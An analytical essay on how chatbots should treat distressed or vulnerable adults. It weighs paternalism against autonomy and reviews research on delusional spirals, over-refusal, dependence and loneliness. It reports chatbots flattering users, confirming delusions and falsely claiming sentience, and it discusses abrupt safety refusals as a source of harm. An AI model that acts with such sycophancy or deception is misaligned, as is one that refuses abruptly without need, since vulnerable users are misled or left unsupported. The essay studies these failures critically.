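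Retiring a model is also less paternalistic than rerouting a message. A company that retires a model removes it for everyone and need not judge whether any particular customer is fit to use it. OpenAI said its reason was to focus on the models most people use. Customers can reasonably demand more than two weeks' warning, but it is harder to see why respect for autonomy would oblige a company to run a model indefinitely.

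In the same announcement, OpenAI again promised a version of ChatGPT for users over 18 and said it was working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". The erotic "adult mode" had already missed its December date. OpenAI shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relied on Financial Times reporting. Engineers had struggled to filter out illegal sexual scenarios, advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and some investors saw little profit in it. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

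OpenAI and the petitioners had been using "adult mode" to mean different things. OpenAI's version was mainly about sexual content, whereas the petitioners wanted control over the router. OpenAI dropped its version because of trouble filtering illegal pornography, which is irrelevant to control over the router. The advisers' worry about attachment applies to both.

### The complaint about Claude's reminder

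Claude users objected to being treated as possible patients. Some could read Anthropic's long conversation reminder in the reasoning Claude displays before it answers. Fitzgerald argues that the reminder's passage on mania and psychosis makes ordinary people who see it doubt their own minds, and that people with a history of mental illness suffer most. His evidence is a worked scenario and some anonymous reports, so it doesn't establish how often Claude wrongly suspected users of being ill.

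Fitzgerald describes the reminder as an order to scan users for symptoms. The passage he quotes is milder, since it begins "If Claude notices signs" and tells the model not to reinforce the beliefs in question. But his complaint still applies if the model receives the instruction because a conversation has grown long, since length then becomes a reason to think about illness. A novelist in her third hour of revisions could reasonably object to that.

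A better reason for the reminder is that Claude can follow its standing instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, whatever state the user is in. A reminder that only repeated those instructions would address this without suggesting anything about the user.

### Notice, opt-outs and age checks

Critics disagree about when chatbots should notify users. The petitioners wanted to be told about every switch to another model, while Fitzgerald wants safeguards to work invisibly, although he also asks for clear information and explicit consent. Both demands can be met if the company explains its rules in advance and labels replies from another model, without displaying instructions that cast suspicion on the user. Such a label is easy to add and removes no protection, so it is hard to find a good argument against it.

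An opt-out is more difficult because the people who feel most attached to a chatbot may be the most likely to turn off its safeguards, and a setting chosen in good health would still apply during a psychotic episode. A limited opt-out would avoid the worst of these problems. An adult could refuse model switches triggered by emotional subjects, while the safeguards for explicit suicidal intent stayed on. The setting could also expire after a few months, so the user would have to choose it again.

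Age verification solves less of the problem than its prominence suggests, because it can show that a user is 35 but not that she is well. OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, treats doubtful cases as under 18, and in some places may ask for identity documents, which Altman concedes is a privacy compromise for adults. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10 per cent in internal testing. Suppose that nine users in ten are adults and that the system misclassifies adults and teenagers at that same rate. Of 1,000 users, it would treat 90 adults as teenagers and 10 teenagers as adults, so half of the 180 people in the teenage version would be adults.

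Mistakes in age prediction matter more now that the teenage and adult versions of ChatGPT differ so much. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teenage version, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, uses no romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Common Sense Media tested the age prediction by sending 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned middle school and puberty, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages but never moved the accounts to the teenage version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. This is a poor result, although a week of test prompts may not reproduce how OpenAI's system treats a real teenager, since it also considers an account's age and pattern of use.

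Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version proves OpenAI knows which features are harmful and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. Societies let adults have things they keep from children, such as alcohol, so the difference between the two versions proves less than he thinks. But an adult who prefers a chatbot that never pretends to have feelings should be able to choose one, and a company that took adult choice seriously would offer it.

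### Preferences set in advance

Adults can also decide while calm how they want the system to treat them in a crisis. OpenAI introduced a feature of this kind in May 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. The contact then gets a brief message without any chat details. ChatGPT continues to show crisis lines.

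Because the user consents to this intervention, it is less open to the charge of paternalism than any other measure so far. But she can remove the contact whenever she likes, including when she most needs one.

A preference for less intervention is the harder case. Suppose a man who once had a bad experience with a crisis line tells a chatbot in March never to show him hotline numbers. In October he writes that he intends to end his life that night. Dworkin's essay on paternalism discusses Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be set free. The usual lesson is that the calm choice should prevail. The man's calm choice was to have less protection, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the chatbot should withhold the number.

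That depends on what he meant in March. He may just have been tired of seeing a hotline number every time he mentioned a bad day, without having considered a night like this one. If so, showing the number now wouldn't override any decision he made. Because the system cannot determine which he meant, and a wrong guess could be fatal, there is good reason for it to show the number once, acknowledge his earlier request and ask whether he would rather reach someone he trusts. Feinberg allows for this kind of brief check.

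If he then asks for help, the system should give it at once, because he had the right to revoke his March instruction. If he rejects the hotline again, he wants now what he wanted when calm, and respecting his autonomy requires the system to stop repeating the number. It does not require the system to treat his plan as settled. His request covered only hotlines, so it did not permit the system to ignore the danger, stop urging him towards other help or help him carry out the plan.

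A better setting would prompt him in March to say whether the preference should hold even if he spoke of ending his life, which would remove most of the guesswork. If he said yes, respect for autonomy would favour honouring the preference, though California's rule on crisis referrals might not allow it.

### Loneliness and the limits of restriction

Some defenders of adult choice argue that restrictions would leave lonely people worse off. After China's rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026, some companies disabled their companions' personalities rather than comply, which upset many users. In August the British therapist Amy Sutton told TechRadar, in *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, that loneliness is a real problem and that banning apps that relieve it "may just push the issue elsewhere". She blames loneliness on the closure of pubs, youth clubs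 and other places where people used to learn how to form relationships. She also says AI fills a vital gap for people whom human services have repeatedly failed.

Sutton does not claim that restrictions increase loneliness. They would if companions relieve loneliness and nothing replaces them, but she is speaking from clinical judgement and offers no figures. Researchers quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* suspect that for people with few friends the relief is short-lived, and that heavy use reduces what human contact they have. Both accounts could be true of different people, which counts against a ban and also against assuming that every user is better off without restrictions. Sutton wants more regulation and says that most of these tools "are designed to keep users coming back for more".

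### Whether a choice shaped by the product is free

Her remark leads to the most serious objection to the autonomy position. If a company builds a product to create attachment, a user's wish to keep using it may be more the company's doing than their own. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the #keep4o protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to oppose its retirement.

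This is too sweeping as a description of the whole protest. Some posts in the smaller #Keep4o study came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and lost the model without warning, which is an ordinary customer's grievance. Grief also doesn't make a preference irrational, since people grieve for things they had good reason to value.

The objection needs some limit as a claim about freedom, because friends, churches and novels also shape what people want. Dworkin's test of reflective endorsement supplies one, since a person can reflect on how she came to have a desire as well as on the desire itself. A user passes if she knows that the company trained the chatbot to be warm and still values talking to it. A user who keeps talking because she believes that it loves her and would suffer if she left is acting on a false belief. Correcting that belief is soft paternalism at most, as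 is helping a user who has tried to stop and cannot.

Even if the objection is right, it gives the company little authority to overrule its users, because the company made the product that shaped their wishes and has its own interest in which wishes it indulges. If the design is manipulative, the obvious remedy is to change it and tell people how it works, not to secretly swap the model in the middle of a conversation.

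## The case for staying in the conversation

Redesigning a chatbot takes months, so it won't help a man who is telling one tonight that he can't go on. People who hold the third position begin their argument with users like him. They accept that a chatbot needs limits and must sometimes refuse a request, but regard withdrawing from a distressed person as a harm in itself.

Unlike the other two camps, people who want chatbots to stay in the conversation judge an intervention by whether support continues afterwards. Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing kept long conversations from going wrong, so someone who wants companies to step in could welcome it. But it would also have cut off a grieving user after her fifth message. Defenders of adult choice object to a silent switch between models because nobody asked the user. Those who want the chatbot to stay care more about what the new model does.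 If it continues the conversation with the same care, they have less to object to, but if it recites a hotline number and changes the subject, the user has lost that support.

The case for staying in the conversation depends on separating a request from the person who makes it. A chatbot can refuse to give someone dangerous information and still talk to them about why they want it.

### How a refusal could do harm

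Ni and Yang (2025) develop this idea in the most detail in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when, for safety reasons, it ends an emotionally charged conversation with no transition. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than the original trouble, much like the harm from medical treatment that doctors call iatrogenic.

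The mechanism they propose runs roughly like this:

1. A user discloses something painful, and the chatbot replies warmly and without judgement.
2. The user comes to feel safe, and may begin to treat the chatbot as a confidant.
3. A more serious disclosure triggers a safeguard. The chatbot stops, or gives a scripted line in place of its earlier warmth.
4. The user doesn't know why this happened, takes it as rejection and feels ashamed.
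5. The user becomes less willing to seek help again, from a chatbot or from a person.

The most serious disclosures are the most likely to trigger the safeguard, so the break tends to come when the user most needs steadiness. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which describes how infants bond with their caregivers and how adults form close relationships. The theory suggests that people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression would react worst to such a break.

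If this is right, it weakens one premise of the case for stepping in, that an unwanted interruption can usually be undone. Someone who stops asking for help after one bad refusal continues to go without it long after the chat has ended.

But the paper is a conceptual viewpoint and contains no outcome data, as Ni and Yang acknowledge. Their main example is one anonymised post from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The user who wrote it had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted, and was left distressed and isolated. They also cite an interview study in which users called refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling". This evidence doesn't show how often refusals cause such harm. Users who trigger safeguards are also more distressed to begin with, so many would fare badly later even if the refusal had no effect on them. Ni and Yang recognise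 this problem and call for research that isolates the effect of how a chatbot refuses.

The early steps of the argument are easy to believe. The last step matters most but has the least support, since someone disappointed by a chatbot might just as easily call a friend.

### Abandonment and the limits of the therapist analogy

Ni and Yang take their standard from psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly and without a transition counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. A therapist may stop seeing a client, but she should prepare him for it and help him find other care. She may also restrict him, for example by arranging a hospital admission he doesn't want, without abandoning him, provided she explains what she is doing and stays involved while others make him safe.

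The analogy is weakest in explaining where the duty comes from. A therapist has it because she accepted the man as a client. He gave informed consent, they agreed on goals, and a professional body can discipline her. Ni and Yang concede that a chatbot has no informed consent from its users, no shared goals with them and no professional accountability. A company can therefore argue that it cannot have abandoned a client because it never accepted anyone as one.

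Even if that answer is right, a weaker duty could remain. In English and American law a stranger generally has no duty to rescue anyone, but a person who begins a rescue can be liable for leaving the victim worse off, for instance because other helpers went home. A similar duty could apply to a chatbot that has talked for three hours with a man who would otherwise have phoned his brother. It would not apply if the chatbot had told him at the start what it could not do and he had made other plans as a result. On this view a company can avoid abandoning people by continuing to support them or by not inviting them to rely on it.

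### A refusal in stages

Ni and Yang propose the Compassionate Completion Standard, a protocol that turns a refusal into a sequence of ten steps. In an invented example, Tomas, 41, asks a chatbot to help him divide the household bills after his marriage ends, then mentions that he isn't sleeping and feels useless.

At this point the system detects that Tomas wants emotional support, and the chatbot tells him that it is an AI with safety rules and that it will explain what is happening if they reach a sensitive subject. Ni and Yang compare this to informed consent in therapy. Tomas has not said anything alarming yet, so he has no reason to hear the notice as an accusation.

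An hour later he writes that everyone would be better off without him. The software flags the message, but the chatbot continues the conversation. It suggests that they slow down (the "soft hold"), then tells him that it makes sense to feel overwhelmed after what he has been through. This validation is meant to calm him by letting him feel heard.

Tomas now asks for help with a farewell letter to his sister. The chatbot declines to write it and explains that its safety rules limit what it can do, using ordinary language because the standard doesn't allow policy codes at this step. It asks how that feels to hear, then offers two to four safe options, such as a grounding exercise (which turns attention to one's immediate surroundings), a message to someone he trusts, or a plan for calling a helpline. Tomas says he has thought of ringing his sister but doesn't want to be a burden. The chatbot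 asks what would make calling her easier. This technique comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about a change.

He gets angry and writes that the chatbot is getting rid of him like everyone else. The chatbot acknowledges how strong the feeling is, in a steady tone that doesn't sound scripted. It then takes responsibility for the refusal, saying something like "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." This addresses the shame that the theory predicts.

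In the last three steps, the chatbot helps Tomas work out what he will say to his sister, asks whether the plan suits him, then sums up what he has done and tells him how they can resume later.

Much of this is sensible, and a good crisis-line volunteer would probably recognise it. But Tomas hears of a helpline too late, only after several exchanges, although he spoke much earlier of people being better off without him. A company could fix this by showing the number as soon as a message is flagged and letting the conversation continue, as Anthropic's banner does.

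The handover also does less than it seems to. In a clinic, a "warm handoff" means that one professional introduces the patient to the next, but here nobody receives Tomas. If he closes the app and never rings his sister, no one else will know about the evening. Mrs Habib had the same complaint about what happened with her son.

Some of the sample wording is also misleading. In one line the chatbot speaks of what is "safe for both of us", which implies that it could be in danger too. This conflicts with Ni and Yang's call, elsewhere in the paper, for a legal guarantee that users know a chatbot's empathy is simulated and can fail.

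They acknowledge that the largest risk of a staged refusal is that it keeps a person in a dangerous conversation for longer than a short refusal does. They ask for randomised trials to check whether the model's behaviour gets worse during that time. Since models' behaviour can deteriorate over many messages, extra turns at the worst moment may do harm even if every reply is kind.

### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

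Anthropic's published policies come close to this third position. In its protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says that when users express distress, Claude should remain supportive and also encourage them to turn to other people. Anthropic justifies this with research on crisis intervention, which finds that reducing people's isolation and making them feel heard helps them.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith give a reason for not relying on a simple rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They worry that training a model to follow this rule even where it doesn't serve the person would teach it more broadly that covering itself matters more than the person's needs. This is a hypothesis about how training generalises, and the document offers no experiment for this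 case. Critics of the lawsuits fear the same failing in companies.

The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 gets down to particulars. Anthropic tells Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of completing the task, and to voice its concerns directly and offer resources. Two of its instructions pull against the Compassionate Completion Standard:

- Claude should not reflect painful feelings back in a way that amplifies them, whereas Ni and Yang want the chatbot to match the user's intensity.
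- Claude should avoid recounting the conversation when it raises a concern, whereas their protocol ends with a summary.

Anthropic tells Claude not to ask questions that assess how much danger the person is in. Ni and Yang's protocol has no such questions either, though a clinician would normally ask them.

Validation also needs a limit. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) points to a new line in the prompt that forbids Claude to tell anyone that self-harm helps, even if the user has just said so. A chatbot can accept that a feeling is real without agreeing with the conclusion the person draws from it.

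A general instruction in the Opus 5 prompt's section on refusals could undo some of this. It says that shorter replies are safer "if the conversation feels risky or off". Anthropic probably had misuse in mind, but the instruction makes no exception for distress, and Ni and Yang would expect a user to take a sudden run of short answers as rejection.

Businesses that build on Claude can narrow its role further. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should generally follow a company's instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. That is reasonable for an airline's help desk, and it fits Ni and Yang's own proposal that a chatbot's duties should depend on whether it acts as a companion, an informal counsellor or something else. But a passenger who mentions despair still needs to be told where else to get help.

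Anthropic has also tested an approach close to the third position. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, it checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 per cent and the older Opus 4.1 in 56 per cent. Anthropic wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as an appropriate response.

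Progress has not been steady. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said it had largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt used on its website. This fix is fragile because the prompt's influence can fade in long conversations, and apps that other companies build on the model don't use it.

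### Ending a chat with someone at risk

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company did this mainly in case Claude's own welfare matters, after the model showed apparent distress at persistent abuse and harmful requests in tests. Anthropic told Claude not to end conversations where users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others".

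Anyone who holds the third position would insist on this exception, since people in crisis can be abusive. If Tomas had spent ten messages swearing at Claude, the exception would keep the conversation open as long as Claude recognised the danger he was in. It does less for someone who is desperate but doesn't seem to be in imminent danger.

It is unclear whether the exception still stands. The published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a chat after a single warning if a user mistreated it, but Willison found that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions the tool for ending chats. Claude's description of the unpublished rules to him did not mention people at risk. Anthropic may well have kept the exception, but outsiders can't check, and it is one of the rules that matter most to a user in crisis.

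### Whether the chatbot replaces people

A chatbot that never ends a conversation may lead a person to stop looking for other people to talk to. It replies at any hour and the user doesn't have to support it in return, so friends and therapists can start to seem slow and demanding.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this worry. The team includes the two Data & Society researchers who want chatbots to connect people in crisis to professionals. It interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Some chatbot sessions lasted four hours. One man who cut back after long daily use noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and called it an addiction. A woman said the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist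 then resolved what the chatbot had made worse.

For most participants in the same study, the chatbot had filled gaps left by other support. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Another had moved to the United States and struggled to find a therapist. A third wanted a person to talk to and didn't have one. Taking the chatbot away would not have given these people a therapist.

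Vecchione and colleagues recruited only people who were already using chatbots this way, so they can't say what would have happened if those people hadn't. The two findings can also both be true, because a chatbot may fill a gap at first and, months later, be part of the reason the gap is still there.

Supporters of staying can also distinguish helping someone through a crisis from being available indefinitely. Therapists end sessions, usually with the next one scheduled, without abandoning their clients. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and want Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. That is a good answer for one terrible night, but it is less convincing for someone who comes back every evening for a year, because a chatbot can recommend friends each time and still be easier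 to talk to than they are.

Anthropic seems unsure how far such safeguards should go. In its Fable 5 prompt, it told Claude not to foster over-reliance, and never to ask a person to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to continue. Ni and Yang's final step, in which the chatbot invites the user back, would have broken that rule. Anthropic dropped the rule from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig guesses that the rule may have caused abrupt endings or, less charitably, that it reduced use. Anthropic still tells Claude not to ask users to stay once they are ready to leave.

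A randomised trial could do much to settle the disagreement. Half the users who trigger a safeguard would get a short referral, and the other half a staged conversation that ends with a plan. Researchers would then count how many in each group had spoken to a friend, clinician or crisis line within a week, and measure each group's hours with the chatbot three months later. The second group should have more human contact if Ni and Yang are right, but less human contact and more hours with the chatbot if staying makes it a substitute for people. The researchers would also need to check the longer conversations for dangerous replies and record what help each person had at the start, since the effect may depend on whether they have friends.

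Human contact is common enough to study. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 13 per cent. Serious harm is much rarer. If it affected 2 in 10,000 of these users in the following month, and staying in the conversation halved that rate, the trial would need about 235,000 people in each group. No university could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, under independent ethical review.

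## Whether long emotional conversations weaken a user's judgement

Interrupting an adult who has been confiding in a chatbot for four hours is soft paternalism if her judgement is impaired and hard paternalism if it is sound. The case for stepping in with adults therefore depends heavily on whether long emotional conversations weaken people's judgement.

Doctors and courts in England and Wales assess impaired judgement under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test concerns one decision at one time, so a patient who cannot decide about surgery on Monday may be able to on Thursday. The Act also says that an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity, so talking to a chatbot until four in the morning before an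 early shift does not by itself show that a user lacks capacity.

Feinberg adds that the graver and less reversible the harm someone risks, the more voluntary their choice must be before other people have to respect it. A tired woman's decision to stop taking her heart medication would have to meet a much higher standard than her decision to keep chatting.

### Four conditions and the capacity to choose

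Suppose four people have each been talking to a chatbot from midnight until four in the morning. A student has just written that he intends to die before morning. An accountant believes that she has discovered faster-than-light travel and that the security services are watching her. A widower has promised himself every night this week that he would stop at one o'clock. The fourth is the nurse writing about her mother's death.

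The student is in an acute crisis. Suicidal thoughts don't automatically remove a person's capacity, but extreme distress can make it impossible to imagine feeling any different, and the worst of it often passes within hours or days. Because his choice can't be undone, Feinberg's standard is at its highest. A brief intervention is therefore justified even if nobody is sure how impaired he is, but that doesn't give a company authority over his conversations a month later.

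The accountant has a delusion, a fixed belief that she will not give up despite contrary evidence. It may damage her judgement on only one subject, so that she can still do a client's tax return but can't sensibly weigh whether to resign and announce her discovery. A chatbot could settle the nurse's case by asking whether she is all right, but the same question would not reveal the accountant's delusion, because she would sincerely answer that she has never been better.

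The widower understands his situation but can't carry out his own decision. A cut-off time that he sets for himself in the afternoon would help him do what he wants. If he knew how the late nights harmed him and still preferred them, his heavy use would be a choice, and cutting him off would be hard paternalism.

Nothing is wrong with the nurse's judgement. She may be tired by four, but so is someone who has stayed up with a novel.

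People can move from one of these conditions to another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A judgement about someone's state may therefore be out of date a few hours later.

### Delusional spirals in real transcripts

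Moore and colleagues studied people like the accountant. They collected chat logs from 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them members of a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message using 28 descriptions, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient. They checked 560 labels by hand, and the model's labels matched the human majority's 77.9 per cent of the time.

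Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users and chatbots also seem to have encouraged each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

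In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that such a feedback loop can amplify false beliefs even in people who use a chatbot mainly for practical purposes. The transcripts are consistent with that, but they can't show that the loop caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, and mostly lacked diagnoses. Some of their labels also cover ordinary behaviour. For example, the researchers count a reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, as a sign of sycophancy, though counsellors do this deliberately.

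Impaired judgement could also lead to long conversations. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so a twelve-hour session may be a symptom of an episode that began before the user opened the app. The chatbot could still have made the episode worse. A psychiatrist would want to know when the episode began, but a chat log often can't show this because it may not cover all of the person's chatbot use and doesn't record their life before it.

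*DelusionEval* (2026) better isolates the chatbot's contribution. The researchers gave current models 589 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the models continued to show behaviours typical of these spirals. Since every model received the same histories, differences between their replies come from the models, not the users. The test can't show how a deluded person would have reacted to a better reply.

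### How often judgement goes wrong in ordinary use

Studies of people who report harm can't show how common it is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and had Claude models rate it on a four-point scale from none to severe.

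Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. That category includes cases where Claude confirmed a delusion and cases where it made something up. Rates were higher in more personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

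In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most kept the belief, which supports the premise that the person affected may be the last to notice. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

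None of these figures measures how often users' judgement was impaired. Sharma and colleagues state that their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities". A woman who sends her sister a cruel message that Claude wrote may have been fully able to write a better one. In that case she took bad advice, as people do from friends, and an intervention that treated her as incapable would be based on a mistaken account of what happened.

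The study's summaries also suggest that some deluded users still try to check their beliefs against reality. In one group of conversations, users sought a second opinion by repeatedly asking things like "am I crazy?", but Claude treated technical glitches and chance timing as proof of surveillance. An honest answer might not have helped users whose beliefs were already fixed, but it would have given the others a chance to reconsider without interfering with anyone's choices.

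The researchers also rated users' vulnerability separately, which comes closer to measuring capacity. About one conversation in 300 was rated severe, meaning that the user was in acute crisis or had severely compromised capacity. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. But the vulnerability may well have come first, because many of these users had suffered bereavements or medical emergencies. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate and severe cases could still have been confused.

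Anthropic's earlier study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), is more reassuring. It analysed 131,484 emotional conversations, 2.9 per cent of a sample of about 4.5 million. In those with at least six messages from the user, the company compared the tone of the user's first three messages with that of the last three. Users typically sounded slightly more positive by the end in conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and personal advice.

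This is some evidence against the fear that emotional chats usually make people feel worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the result may partly reflect people's tendency to describe a problem first and then discuss what to do about it. The company didn't measure lasting effects or dependence, and left delusions and extreme use for separate study. Mood is also a poor guide to judgement. The accountant's messages would probably grow more cheerful as the night went on, so her conversation would count towards the positive result.

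### Loneliness and dependence

Most research on companion chatbots measures well-being or loneliness rather than judgement. The best-known recent study is *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The team, mostly from Stanford, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

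Of the users surveyed, 11.8 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using the service, though 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, even after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. The gap (a coefficient of -0.48) was about as large as the one between single users and other users (-0.47). Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, but not in the donated chats.

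Zhang and colleagues report that companionship was associated with even lower well-being among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more. This matters for safeguards because it seems to link lower well-being to the long, intimate conversations that people worry about. However, it is their least secure result. They measured companionship in three ways, and the effect of intensity was statistically significant in only one, which was based on the main purpose users stated. Only about 130 people gave companionship as that purpose. The effect of confiding was also significant on that measure, but not when the team classified people by how they described their chatbot.

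Press coverage claimed more than the data support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's loneliness rose. The paper offers another explanation, that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and use them intensively.

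An experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had a similar problem a year earlier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But because participants chose their own hours, the researchers couldn't tell whether heavy use caused these outcomes or whether the people who chose it were already prone to them. In the randomised comparison of topics, personal conversation made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to leave them less dependent.

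Dependence is hard even to define. According to a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, the studies it covered do not establish either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a bond in which people turn to someone for safety when they are frightened and become distressed at separation. Addiction involves losing control and carrying on despite harm, and someone can spend many hours on something without either.

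The widower's difficulty is real whether or not it has a psychiatric name. But without an established disorder, a company can't treat heavy use as a sign that someone has lost control. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as severely dependent, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and the summary includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone". That could describe someone who is losing their independence, or equally someone who has long struggled to organise daily life and has found an aid that works. Taking the aid away would leave that second user less able to run their own life.

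### Whether loneliness comes before the chatbot or after it

A survey can make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose people who score 7 out of 10 for loneliness start using a companion chatbot and it brings them down to 6, while people who score 4 don't use one and stay at 4. A researcher who surveys both groups afterwards will find that users are two points lonelier than non-users, even though the chatbot made every user less lonely.

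Studies that follow the same people over time show which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people tended to use chatbots for company more later on, and greater use tended to precede more loneliness. If both findings are right, loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

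The evidence that chatbot use in turn leaves people less connected is shaky. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still increased their chatbot use four months later, but no further loss of connection followed. The researchers described their analysis as exploratory and urged caution. The order of events also can't rule out a third cause. For example, depression could lead someone to start talking to a chatbot and, two months later, to stop seeing friends.

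*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, proposes that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being because users have less contact with other people. Depression could also produce this pattern. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media data for a quasi-experiment, comparing before-and-after changes in people who took up a chatbot with changes in similar people who didn't. This avoids relying on people's memory of how they felt, but the comparison depends on how well the two groups are matched, and posts may not reveal why one of two similar people wanted a companion.

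Random assignment deals with this problem, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the rest for one. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they went back to using AI. The statistical evidence is moderate, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.02, and participants knew which group they were in.

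This is the best evidence so far that using chatbots can itself make people lonelier, but it is weak evidence about emotional conversations, because 84.4 per cent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They explained that when they had no assistant to ask, they asked other people for help. If that is the mechanism, a safeguard that looks for sad or intimate messages would miss the cause of the loneliness.

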